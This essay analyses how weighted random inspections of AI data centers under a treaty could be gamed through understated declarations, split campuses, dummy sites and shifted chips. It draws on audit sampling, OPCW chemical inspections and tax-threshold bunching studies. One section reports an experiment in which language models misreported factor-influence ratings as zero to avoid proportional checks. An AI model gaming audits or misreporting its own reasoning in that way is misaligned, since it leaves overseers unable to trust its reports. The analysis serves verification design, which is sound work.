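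A site that declares more accelerators than it holds resembles an inflated customer balance, because overstating its size raises its chance of a visit. Undeclared accelerators resemble an unrecorded debt, because leaving them out lowers that chance. If one of the example state's largest sites declares 200,000 accelerators and holds 50,000, its selection probability is 0.80. If it declares 50,000 and holds 200,000, the probability is 0.24. The discrepancy is 150,000 accelerators in both cases, but inspectors are 3.4 times as likely to visit the site when it overstates.

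Auditors also draw different conclusions from a clean sample depending on the direction of the error. A balance recorded at $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000. This limit lets them calculate how much overstatement could remain after they have found no errors. With *n* draws and a 5% risk of being wrong, Berger and colleagues' formula for the widely used Stringer bound gives

upper limit = total recorded amount × (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))

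A clean sample of 100 balances limits the overstatement to about 3% of the total. Four clean visits in the example state, drawn with replacement, would limit the number of missing accelerators to about 527,000, which is weak assurance. Surplus accelerators have no such limit, because a site that declares 1,000 can have at most 1,000 missing but any number undeclared. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) therefore recommends a different sampling method when auditors expect understatements larger than the recorded amounts.

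Changing the formula isn't enough to catch items missing from the books. Sampling the recorded items can't reveal the omitted ones, according to *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. Auditors need a source that includes the omitted items. To check whether a company has recorded all its sales, they can trace each delivery from its shipping documents to the accounts. To look for unrecorded debts, they can start from the payments it made after the end of the year and work backwards.

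GAO makes the same distinction. A test of *existence* starts from the record and checks that the item is real, while a test of *completeness* starts from an independent source and checks that the item is in the record. Inspectors inside a data center can do both, because they can start from either the list or the racks. When they choose which site to visit, they have only the list, unless they also have an independent source such as suppliers' records of the chips delivered to the state.

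### When a small understatement achieves nothing

The gain from understatement disappears where inspectors would visit the site anyway. With six visits a year, both of the example state's largest sites are certain to be chosen. If one of them declares *d* accelerators, the other remains certain, and inspectors divide the remaining five visits among sites with a declared total of 600,000 + *d*. The selection probability of the understated site is

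5 × *d* / (600,000 + *d*)

as long as this is below 1, which happens only when *d* is below 150,000. The state can therefore leave out a quarter of the site's accelerators without making a visit any less likely. Declaring 100,000 lowers the probability to 0.71, and declaring 50,000 lowers it to 0.38. The extra penalty needed to stop a declaration of 50,000 is 1.6 times (*B* + *F*), compared with 2.4 times when inspectors make four visits.

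With ten visits, the site is certain to be chosen unless the state declares fewer than 75,000. More visits thus force the state to tell a larger lie, which outside observers are more likely to notice. They don't help with a site declared near zero, and they help little with the smallest sites, whose true size is far too low to guarantee a visit.

### Splitting sites and adding dummies

A state could also change how many facilities it declares. Suppose it describes one campus with 200,000 accelerators as four facilities with 50,000 each. With four visits a year, each part has a selection probability of 0.20, so the expected number of visits to the campus is still 0.80.

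This follows from strict proportionality. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which deals with people who fake the data used to judge them, shows that when the chance of detection rises more than proportionally with the size of a fake, dividing the fake between two equally costly methods is better for the faker than concentrating it in one. The extreme case for data centers is a rule of always visiting the four largest sites. Splitting the campus would then rank all four parts below the sites with 75,000 accelerators and reduce the expected number of visits from one to zero.

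Under equal-chance selection, splitting the campus would give it four of the 23 entries and raise its expected number of visits from 0.20 to 0.70. A state would do better to declare several sites as one.

Even under size-proportional selection, a violator can gain something by splitting a campus into parts. If inspectors decide on each facility independently, the average number of visits stays the same, but in some years they visit two or more of the parts, so the chance that they visit the campus at all falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Inspectors can avoid this in a systematic draw by keeping the parts next to each other when they shuffle the list. The parts then cover 200,000 consecutive numbers, as the whole campus did, and the chance of a visit stays at 0.80. The agreement would also have to let inspectors see the whole campus on that visit. If they could enter only the part they had drawn, a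 violation confined to one part would have a 0.20 chance of detection.

Weighting by size has a clearer advantage against dummy sites. Suppose the state sets up 20 rooms with 20 accelerators each and declares them all. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, the 400 accelerators would cost about $12.5 million. If every facility had an equal chance of selection, the dummy sites would double the number of facilities and halve each real site's probability, from 0.20 to 0.10. Under size-proportional selection, the declared total would rise only to 1,000,400 accelerators, and the probability of a visit to one of the largest sites would still round to 0.800.

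Under size-proportional selection, the state would have to declare another 1,000,000 accelerators across the dummy sites to halve the other sites' probabilities of inspection. If those accelerators didn't exist, the dummies would be the riskiest entries in the declaration for the state. With 50,000 accelerators declared at each dummy, inspectors would visit two dummies in an average year. They would visit at least one in 88% of years if they decided on each site independently.

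### What a visit reveals about the declaration

A violating state also has to consider what inspectors will see if they come. Wasil and colleagues expect inspectors at a declared data center to check its total computing power against the agreed limits. At a site that holds 200,000 accelerators and declares 50,000, three out of four chips are undeclared. If inspectors check five random chips against the declaration, the chance that all five were declared is about one in a thousand.

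A prohibited training run may be much harder to recognize, because the same chips can do permitted and prohibited work. If a visit to an honestly declared site reveals the run with probability *e*, but a visit to an understated site always reveals the surplus and leads inspectors to the run, the condition for understatement becomes

*q* / *p* < *e* × (*B* + *F*) / (*B* + *F* + *S*)

If *e* is one half, the extra penalty needed to deter a declaration of 50,000 falls from 2.4 to 0.7 times (*B* + *F*). If *e* is below 0.29, the state is better off declaring the true size even without an extra penalty. It will get more visits, but inspectors will probably miss the violation. Understatement is therefore most attractive when the violation would be obvious to anyone inside the building.

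For surplus accelerators, such as smuggled chips, the state doesn't have this choice. Declaring them would reveal the violation, so leaving them off the list is part of the offense. The state can still choose where to put them. Undeclared accelerators don't raise a site's selection probability, so a site hiding 5,000 of them has a 0.06 chance of a visit if it is one of the smallest and a 0.80 chance if it is one of the largest.

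The state might also hide the surplus from visitors, for example behind a false wall, so that a visit would reveal neither the surplus nor the run. This is difficult on a large scale because of the power the accelerators use. At Colossus 2's rate, 200,000 accelerators need about 435 MW of IT power and 50,000 need about 109 MW, so inspectors who could read the site's power meters would see about four times the expected load. If the state left only a tenth of the accelerators off the list, it could blame the small difference on cooling or ordinary servers, but the chance of a visit would fall only from 0.80 to 0.73.

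## What happened when scrutiny followed declared size

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have chosen many of their sites by a weighted lottery for more than a decade, with weights based on what states declare. Their records show how the lottery works in practice, but not whether states adjust their declarations to avoid visits. Tax records are better evidence on that question because economists can compare what firms report on either side of a threshold where scrutiny increases.

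### The score for a chemical plant

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, visits ordinary chemical plants because some of them could switch to making weapons. The treaty requires it to choose these plants at random. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes the method that has applied since 2012. Staff first give every site a score:

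score = *N*^1.5 × *M* × *G* × *P* × *A*

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Relevant plants on the site | The number of plants |
| *M* | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| *G* | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| *P* | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if any plant on the site makes them, otherwise 1 |
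| *A* | Time since the last inspection | Years since the visit divided by 10, or 1 if there was none in the past ten years |

A site's score depends far more on the type of product it makes than on the amount. A site with one plant that produces 5,000 tonnes a year of the least sensitive products scores 3. The same site scores 147 if its products are in the most sensitive group and contain phosphorus.

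Production is the closest equivalent to a data center's size, and higher production can lower a site's score. A site that makes 5,000 tonnes gets three times the score of an otherwise identical site that makes 50,000, probably because the largest plants make bulk chemicals with specialized equipment that would be hard to convert to making weapons. A state that wanted fewer visits to a site making 9,000 tonnes could therefore overstate its production, since declaring 10,000 tonnes would cut the score by two-thirds. At a site making 1,100 tonnes, the state would benefit from understating production.

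### From score to selection probability

Staff then divide the sites into four pools. They rank each state's uninspected sites by score and split them into thirds. The top thirds from all states form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

Gülay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, give the figures for 2015, when 4,278 sites were eligible and the budget allowed 169 inspections. Of these, 34 were repeat visits. The other 135 were split 85% to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C, or about 115, 13 and 7 visits. On average, a site had a 4% chance of a visit. Because the three pools were about the same size, a site in pool A was on average 17 times as likely to get a visit as one in pool C.

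Within each pool, the draw balances the scores against geography. Each state receives two kinds of points:

geographic points = 1 + √(number of the state's sites in the pool) / 2

technical points = 1 + √(sum of those sites' scores) / 2

The chance that the next site comes from the state is the average of the state's share of all geographic points and its share of all technical points. Each site in the state gets an equal share of the geographic part of that chance, and a share of the technical part in proportion to its score.

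The square roots limit how many inspections go to states with large chemical industries. A state with 4 sites in a pool gets 2 geographic points, and a state with 100 sites gets 6. The second state has 25 times as many sites but only three times as many points, so each of its sites is about one-eighth as likely to be chosen on the geographic half of the calculation. An AI agreement between two countries could avoid this step by fixing the number of visits to each.

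Dividing half of the chance equally also weakens the effect of the score. Suppose a state has ten sites in a pool, one with a score of 100 and nine with a score of 10, and that its geographic and technical shares are equal. The high-scoring site is then about 4 times as likely to get a visit as each of the others, not 10 times. If the state understated that site enough to bring its score almost to zero, the site would still keep about a sixth of its original chance, provided it stayed in the same pool. The equally divided half thus sets a minimum probability that doesn't depend on the declared details. But a much lower score would usually move the site to a lower pool, where inspectors make far fewer visits.

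Under the OPCW's simpler method before 2008, every state had the same chance of selection, and inspectors then chose a plant within the selected state. A state with one plant was therefore as likely to get a visit as a state with hundreds. The current method is still officially an interim measure, because the treaty also calls for selection to take account of member states' proposals, and the states have not agreed on how to do this.

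### What the draws have produced

The OPCW reports each year on how well the lottery directs inspectors to the most relevant sites. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of those eligible in both 2021 and 2022. They received 37% of the inspections planned for 2021 and 40% of those planned for 2022, according to the 2022 and 2023 editions of the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*.

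Inspectors were therefore concentrating on high-scoring sites, but less than the OPCW's 2011 prediction that 54% of inspections would go to them. One possible reason for the shortfall is that a site leaves pool A after its first inspection, so fewer high-scoring sites remain to be picked from it.

Nearly all of the targeting came from dividing sites into pools. Within pool A in 2022, sites scoring 100 or more made up 37% of the sites and received 42% of the planned inspections, while sites scoring below 10 made up 14% and received 25%. The OPCW concludes that the score has little effect within a pool. This is probably because of the geographic points. A country with a small chemical industry may have low-scoring sites in its top third, and the square roots give each of them a relatively high chance of selection.

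Limits on how many inspections each state can receive also change the results of the draw. The annual limit across two categories of chemical site is 20 inspections, or three plus 5% of the sites the state declares in those categories, whichever is lower. The OPCW gives any inspections above a state's limit to other states. In the 2022 draw, the correlation between the number of sites selected in each state and the number eligible there was 0.98. After the OPCW applied the limits, it was 0.89.

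Some states complained that inspectors were returning to the same plants too often, so in 2019 the OPCW changed its selection method to make a quick return less likely, though still possible. Doing the same for data centers would be risky because they can change within months.

During the pandemic, inspectors did not visit many of the selected sites. They completed 55 of the 169 inspections budgeted for 2020 and 38 of the 162 budgeted for 2021.

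### Wrong declarations under the chemical treaty

The OPCW warns that any selection method depends on correct and timely declarations. If a declaration is late, the draw may omit a site or use outdated information about it. An inaccurate declaration may send inspectors to a site that is irrelevant or that they have no right to inspect.

These errors waste a visit, but the visit reveals them. An understated site is less likely to get a visit, so the error is more likely to go unnoticed. Gülay and Forman report that before a draw, staff check the declarations, ask states to clarify them, run several simulated selections and correct the data. Staff then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the selection. These checks should find missing entries and contradictions, but a false declaration that is consistent from year to year would probably pass.

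One encouraging feature of the chemical precedent is that states with very different industries have accepted a lottery weighted by their own declarations, and the lottery has continued without a final agreement on the method. An AI inspectorate could copy the main steps, including the frozen data and the published formula.

The chemical inspection record is much weaker evidence about whether states declare honestly. The performance reports compare the sites selected with the scores that follow from states' declarations, so a state that had understated its sites would look the same in them as an honest one. The incentives to misdeclare also differ from those for data centers. Misstating production can change a chemical site's score by a factor of three at most, whereas omitting a phosphorus compound can cut the score to a seventh. The average chemical site also has only a 4% chance of a visit,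 compared with 80% for the largest data centers in the example state, so it has less to gain from avoiding inspection.

### Spanish firms below €6 million

Spain's tax authority has a Large Taxpayers Unit that monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm, and more experienced ones, than the rest of the authority. The case for it resembles the case for concentrating inspections on large data centers, because its firms are 2% of those filing corporate tax returns but report about 80% of taxable profits. Tax rates and reporting rules are the same just above and just below the threshold, and only the scrutiny changes. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms cluster just below the threshold to avoid the stricter monitoring.

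In the working-paper version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined 285,570 firms with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They counted the firms in narrow bands of revenue and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near €6 million. They used the curve to estimate how many firms would have been in those bands without the Large Taxpayers Unit. There were more firms than estimated just below €6 million and fewer just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

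On average, firms near the line reported €94,000 less revenue than they otherwise would have, or about 1.6%. That average includes many firms that did not respond. Those that did reduced their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

During the same years, firms with revenue below a separate limit could pay a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. That limit rose from €1.5 million to €8 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching below it in any year. Many firms apparently cared more about avoiding the Large Taxpayers Unit than about qualifying for the lower rate.

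### Hiding revenue or earning less

A firm can keep its reported revenue below €6 million by selling less or by concealing some of its sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tried to distinguish the two using firms' reported spending on materials and wages as shares of revenue. The two explanations imply different changes in these shares as reported revenue rises past €6 million.

| Explanation | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
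|---|---|---|
| Firms actually produce less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hide revenue but report costs honestly | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hide revenue, overstate materials and understate wages | Falls | Rises |
| What the data show | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The first prediction assumes that firms hold down their output to stay below the line. Those firms would be more productive than others of the same reported size and so need less of both inputs, and both shares would rise once they were no longer in the comparison. The data instead match the third explanation. Overstating materials reduces the tax on profits and sales, and understating wages reduces payroll tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that a real reduction in output can't explain the pattern by itself, although some firms may also have sold less. In an earlier version of the study, they found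 that revenue growth slowed substantially as firms approached the line from below, which could result from a real reduction in output or from misreporting.

Firms responded most strongly where closer monitoring was likely to find more. In sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing and transport, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels, it was €60,000 to €70,000. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare their records with the seller's. Consumers usually leave no such record. Operators likewise have the most reason to understate a data center's size when an inspection would expose a violation there.

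Evidence about Spanish firms has an important limitation as a guide to states, because firms save tax by reporting less revenue even if it has no effect on monitoring. A state that understates a data center gets no comparable saving. American companies are a better comparison here, because the size measure that affects their chance of an audit does not directly change their tax bill.

### American firms and the $10 million line

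In 2000 and 2001, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) division for large businesses covered corporations with at least $5 million in assets. The threshold rose to $10 million in 2002. In *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) used tax returns and confidential audit records to see whether firms had tried to stay below these thresholds. They studied C corporations, which pay corporate income tax themselves, using the same bunching method as the Spanish study.

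Firms did not bunch below $5 million in 2000 and 2001, or below $10 million in the first two years after the threshold moved. Coming under the large-business division apparently did not by itself change what they reported.

In 2004 the audit rate rose sharply for firms that reported more than $10 million in assets. Over the next two years, a firm just above that line was 13.7 percentage points more likely to face an audit than one just below it. After the audit rate rose, firms near the line reduced their reported assets by about $500,000, or 5%.

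| Years | Difference in audit rates at $10 million, in percentage points | Estimated reduction in reported assets, in $ million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 4.7 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2002–03 | 7.5 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2004–05 | 13.7 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 2006–07 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2008–09 | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2010–11 | 4.4 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The IRS publishes audit rates by firm size every year, so firms could have learned about the change. For 2004–05, DeBacker and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point in the audit rate reduced reported assets by 0.37%.

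Bunching did not always follow the difference in audit rates. Firms did not bunch in 2003, when the difference was 9.7 points, but they seem to have bunched in 2006, when it was only 6.9 points. The estimate for 2010–11 remained at $280,000 after the difference fell to 4.4 points. Firms may take time to notice a change in enforcement, and those that have kept their assets below a line may be slow to grow past it.

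C corporations might instead have been avoiding paperwork. Also from 2004, those with at least $10 million in assets had to file Schedule M-3, a detailed new form explaining differences between their financial statements and their tax returns. To check, DeBacker and colleagues looked at S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on the profits. These firms had to file the form from 2006, but their audit rates were low and did not jump at $10 million. They did not bunch below $10 million in 2006 and 2007, which suggests that C corporations were mainly avoiding audits. But S corporations did bunch there in 2008 and 2009, which makes the evidence less clear.

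The American firms also seem to have responded differently from the Spanish ones. If they had left assets off their tax returns, their profits should have looked unusually high relative to their reported assets. DeBacker and colleagues found no such pattern and think it more likely that the firms actually held fewer assets, though they call this evidence only suggestive. They also found that C corporations below the line in 2003 had about $980,000 less in assets in 2004–10 than a comparison with S corporations would predict.

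Firms just below the line also did not pay unusually low tax rates, as they might have if they had been avoiding audits to hide aggressive tax claims. Even for an ordinary firm, an audit takes time and usually leads to a higher tax bill. DeBacker and colleagues put the expected cost of crossing the line at about $5,670, assuming the firm spends as many hours on an audit as the IRS agent does. That is small compared with $500,000 in assets, so firms may have overestimated the cost or found it inexpensive to hold fewer assets. A state with nothing illegal to hide could likewise go to some trouble to avoid an inspection.

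DeBacker and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Jamaican firms did not bunch below the sales threshold for that country's large-taxpayer office. They suggest that Spanish firms responded to their threshold and Jamaican firms did not, possibly because actual audit rates changed by different amounts in the two countries.

### A jump and a slope

Under these tax rules, scrutiny jumps at one particular size, whereas under size-proportional selection it rises steadily with declared size, so every accelerator left out of the declaration makes a visit slightly less likely. This difference affects how much a site has to understate to reduce scrutiny, which sites have a reason to understate, and how easily inspectors could notice.

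When the audit rate jumps at a size threshold, a small reduction in size can greatly lower the chance of an audit. Between 2000 and 2010, American firms with $10 million to $13 million in assets had an average audit rate of 15%, compared with 6% for those with $7 million to $10 million. A firm slightly above $10 million could therefore cut its chance of an audit by more than half by holding 5% less in assets. Under proportional selection, if the example state declares 5% fewer accelerators at one of its largest sites, the chance of a visit falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. To cut that chance by the same proportion as the firm, the state would have to declare about 70,000 accelerators instead of 200,000.

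The tax studies therefore probably overstate how much size-proportional selection would encourage small understatements. They provide little evidence about large understatements, because a firm far above the line would have to hide much of its business to get below it, and few firms near the line needed to hide that much.

When the probability of inspection rises steadily with declared size, operators also have a reason to understate the size of every site where a visit would be unwelcome, not only those near a threshold. The tax studies were possible because firms clustered just below €6 million or $10 million, which let economists detect the response. Size-proportional selection has no threshold to stay below, so false declarations wouldn't form a visible cluster.

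The OPCW's pools combine features of both. Suppose the example state's inspectors made 85% of their visits to the top third of sites, 10% to the middle third and 5% to the bottom third, and every site within a pool had an equal chance of a visit. If sites of the same size stay together, the pools contain six, six and eight sites. The table gives the average yearly probability of a visit to one of the largest sites if the state understates its size.

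| Declared size of a site with 200,000 accelerators | Size-proportional | Three pools |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 75,000 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 30,000 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 15,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

With pools, declaring 50,000 accelerators doesn't lower a site's chance of a visit, because the site is still among the state's six largest. Declaring 30,000 moves it to the middle pool and cuts that chance by nine-tenths. Pools therefore protect against moderate understatements, but extreme ones reduce the chance of a visit more than they would under size-proportional selection. That could be a good trade where outsiders can estimate a site's size well enough to notice an extreme understatement. But honestly declared sites with 200,000 accelerators get no more visits than those with 75,000.

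The tax evidence applies more directly to the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty exempts clusters below 16 H100s, so states or their companies could build many clusters just under that size. The American results suggest that some would actually keep their clusters that small, which would be legal unless the treaty counted nearby clusters as one.

### Language models under a proportional audit

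Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of selection formula on language models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. Each model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. Only some of these ratings could be checked. Under the proportional rule, a rating's chance of being checked was its share of the sum of all ratings, multiplied by the number of checks. This is the formula for size-proportional selection, with ratings in place of accelerator counts.

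To check a model's rating of how much one part of a question influenced its answer, the experimenters changed that part three times and counted how often the answer changed. In one example, a model has to say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. If replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, the candidate's identity had no measurable influence. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence.

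Even an honest model loses points on average when its ratings are checked. If a part of the question changes the answer half the time, three trials can't produce a result of exactly one half, and the expected loss for an honest rating is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. A rating of zero is never checked under the proportional rule, so it loses no points. The model therefore has an incentive to report that influential parts had no influence, which Zhang and colleagues call suppression.

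They first calculated the best strategy for an imaginary agent that cares only about its score, using 4,000 sets of measurements from real models.

| How checks are chosen | Suppressed to zero | Exaggerated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| In proportion, with a bonus for each reported part that is checked | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independently of the ratings | 0% | 0% | 100% |

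The 63.1% in the first row also appears in the second row, where the agent exaggerated the parts that had no influence. This suggests that the truthful ratings in the first row were mostly for parts whose correct rating was zero, and that the agent suppressed the ratings of nearly all the parts that did have influence.

The bonus was meant to encourage fuller reports, but it made exaggeration profitable. Reserving a tenth of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the ratings worked much better and made about 98% of the ratings truthful. Two other scoring formulas produced the same pattern, so the result does not depend on using squared errors.

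### What real models did

Zhang and colleagues then tested five Chinese models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 200 questions from each of four standard collections covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and common sense.

In the main test, models learned how the checks would work and chose from a menu of reports, including a truthful one and one that rated everything at zero. When the menu listed each report's expected score, the models overwhelmingly chose to suppress their ratings under proportional checks and to tell the truth under independent ones. They adapted much less to the type of check, and chose the truthful report much less often, when they had to work out the best option from a description of the rule.

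The models also played repeated rounds with feedback on their scores. Proportional checks led to more suppression and less accurate ratings, as the theory predicts. In 20-round games with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference appeared early and persisted. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not as proof that the models had found the best strategy.

Models can also give a false zero without any incentive from the audit rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read about a job interview in which Helen failed the math questions and John did well, and answered that John was good at math. Its answer changed when the experimenters changed the candidates' identities, but it had given identity a rating of zero. A proportional check would never have examined that rating. Likewise, if an operator omits a data center by mistake, the omission prevents the visit that could have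 corrected it.

### How far the experiment applies to states

The experiment is good evidence that proportional selection can reward underreporting, since the imaginary agent's best strategy follows from the formula. The real models' choices add less, because picking the highest score from a printed list shows that a model can follow an incentive but not that it would look for one. A government may be more like the models that saw the expected scores in this respect, because its analysts can work out each site's selection probability from a published formula.

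Suppression is more attractive in the experiment than it would be under a treaty, because a model that rates everything at zero gets no checks under the proportional rule and so avoids every penalty. A state can't cancel its inspections this way. If the example state halves the declared size of every site, each site keeps the same share of the total and the same chance of a visit. The state gains only by understating some sites more than others.

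A model that suppresses a rating in the experiment risks only points, whereas a state caught making a false declaration could lose the agreement. That should make states more cautious than the models, unless they are hiding something valuable enough to justify the risk. The experiment also gives the auditor no information about a rating it hasn't checked, but data center inspectors can compare declarations with satellite images and power records before deciding where to go.

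## Rules that reduce the gain from understatement

A state can gain from understating a site's size because the site's chance of a visit depends only on the size the state declares. Inspectors can make part of that chance independent of the declaration, or they can use figures that the state doesn't control. For each rule below, the example state is carrying out a prohibited training run at one of its two sites with 200,000 accelerators, and it can declare any size for that site. As before, the run is worth *B* to the state if inspectors miss it, discovery brings a penalty *F*, and a false size brings an extra penalty *S*.

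### Reserving visits for equal-chance selection

The simplest rule reserves some visits for equal-chance selection. This gives every registered site a floor, meaning a minimum selection probability that doesn't depend on its declared size. If inspectors reserve a share α of their *n* visits and there are *N* registered sites, the selection probability becomes

π_i = α × *n* / *N* + (1 − α) × *n* × *d_i* / *T*

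Inspectors can do this with one systematic draw instead of two separate ones by making each site's run of numbers proportional to π_i. They will still visit four different sites.

If half of the four visits are reserved, the probability of inspecting one of the largest sites drops from 0.80 to 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, while a site declared near zero has a probability of 0.10. The penalty condition for a violating state then requires *S* to be at least 0.50 / 0.10 − 1 = 4 times (*B* + *F*) to deter a declaration near zero.

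| Share of visits reserved | Largest site, declared truthfully | Same site, declared near zero | Extra penalty needed, as a multiple of *B* + *F* | Detection if sizes are true and likelihood is proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | no penalty is enough | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.02 | 36 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
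| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Reserving half the visits loses about half of the advantage that weighting by size has over equal-chance selection, as the last column shows. In return, a finite penalty can deter even the most extreme understatement, but it would have to be four times (*B* + *F*), which is probably still more than a rival state could impose. If the state doesn't fear the extra penalty at all, it will declare almost nothing, and inspectors are left with the figures in the third column, which never exceed the 0.20 that equal-chance selection provides by itself.

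A floor works better against a compliant state that only wants to protect secrets. If half the visits are reserved and a visit to the sensitive site costs that state $10 million more than a visit elsewhere, an extra penalty of $40 million deters every understatement.

The floor also brings back the problem of dummy sites. If the state registers 20 tiny rooms, the floor falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the extra penalty needed doubles from 4 to 8 times (*B* + *F*). To prevent this, inspectors would have to leave very small entries out of the equal-chance part of the draw, but the state could then understate a site's size to fall below that cutoff. The floor does not apply to sites missing from the register.

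### Why a small floor works for models and not for states

Zhang and colleagues, whose imaginary agent became about 98% truthful when a tenth of the checks ignored its ratings, also prove a theorem about this rule. Let Δ_j be the true influence of part *j* of a question, *m* the number of parts, and *t* the number of trials in each check. An honest rating loses *c_j* = Δ_j × (1 − Δ_j) / *t* on average when checked, purely from measurement noise. If the reserved checks are spread evenly, telling the truth beats rating everything at zero whenever

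α > 1 / (1 + *R*), where *R* = (sum of Δ_j) × (sum of Δ_j²) / (*m* × sum of Δ_j × *c_j*)

The proof compares the losses of two models. A model that rates everything at zero avoids the proportional checks, but the reserved checks still show an error of Δ_j on each part. A truthful model is subject to all the checks, but its only loss comes from noise, so a smaller floor is enough when there is less noise. With three trials, the threshold for the floor is 25% if every part changes the answer half the time, and under 4% if every part changes it nine times in ten.

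A violating state loses far more than noise when inspectors check an honest declaration. It loses *B* + *F*, because the visit exposes the training run. Solving the penalty condition for α gives the equivalent threshold for a declaration near zero:

α > *r* / (*r* + *s*)

Here *r* is the site's true size divided by the average size, and *s* is *S* / (*B* + *F*). For one of the largest sites, *r* is 4. Even if the extra penalty were as large as everything else the state stood to lose, inspectors would have to reserve 80% of their visits. A 10% floor would be enough only if the penalty were 36 times (*B* + *F*), as in the table.

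Other assumptions of the theorem also fit states poorly. It assumes that the verifier knows every part of the question, but a state can leave a site out of the register. It also assumes that measurements are right on average, but replica servers can deceive every inspector who sees them. Finally, the theorem compares telling the truth only with total suppression, and Zhang and colleagues relied on simulations to rule out partial distortions. A state with one site to hide would choose a partial distortion, declaring the other 19 sites correctly.

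### A ledger of delivered chips

A chip ledger makes a false figure harder to sustain. It is an independent record of how many accelerators a state has received, compiled mainly from suppliers' sales. The state's declarations must add up to the ledger's total, so if the state removes accelerators from one site's declaration, it has to list them at another.

Suppose the state lists 150,000 of the violating site's accelerators at a site that really holds 75,000. It then declares 50,000 at the violating site, which has a selection probability of 0.20, and 225,000 at the other, which has 0.90. The expected number of visits to the pair is still 1.1, as it was with true declarations, but inspectors would now find 150,000 surplus accelerators at the violating site and 150,000 missing at the other. If they select sites independently, the chance that they visit at least one of the two is 1 − 0.80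 × 0.10 = 0.92, compared with 0.80 if the state had declared the violating site truthfully.

The state can do better by choosing a smaller partner. If it lists 92,500 accelerators at a site with 15,000, both sites declare 107,500, each has a 0.43 probability of inspection, and the chance of exposure is 0.68. Using two of the smallest sites as partners lowers that chance to 0.67, but adding more raises it again. Spreading 150,000 accelerators over all the other sites would be a bad mistake for the state, because about 16% of the listed chips would be missing at each site, and inspectors checking 30 serial numbers would notice this on 99% of visits.

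These figures count a visit to either site as exposure. Inspectors who find accelerators missing have evidence of a false register, but the training run is somewhere else. The agreement has to let them search the state's other sites immediately. Otherwise, moving 150,000 accelerators cuts the chance of finding the run from 0.80 to 0.20, and the ledger does little to help.

The state might also declare fewer accelerators than the ledger's total and offer an excuse. Inspectors can include the unexplained accelerators in the draw by assigning them a range of numbers that belongs to no site. Whenever a number in that range is drawn, inspectors visit a site of their choice. A shortfall of 150,000 accelerators would give them an average of 0.6 such visits a year.

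When a state makes its own chips, suppliers' sales are not independent evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists ways to monitor the factories, including on-site cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, to check that nobody is producing or distributing chips without authorization. A ledger for China would require this kind of access to the plants that make Huawei's accelerators.

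### Retired, stored and smuggled chips

A state could claim that the accelerators it removed from a declaration had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the example state would lose 4,500 accelerators a year, and a claim that 150,000 had broken would not be credible. However, failure rates are uncertain. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Center for a New American Security, 2023) estimated a rate of about 5% a year for Nvidia's A100 under heavy use, or 50,000 accelerators for the example state. A state could also claim that it had scrapped a whole generation of working chips to free up power for better ones.

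Scher and colleagues' draft treaty closes most of this gap. It keeps surplus and decommissioned chips on the register, along with broken ones, and forbids states from destroying any chips without oversight.

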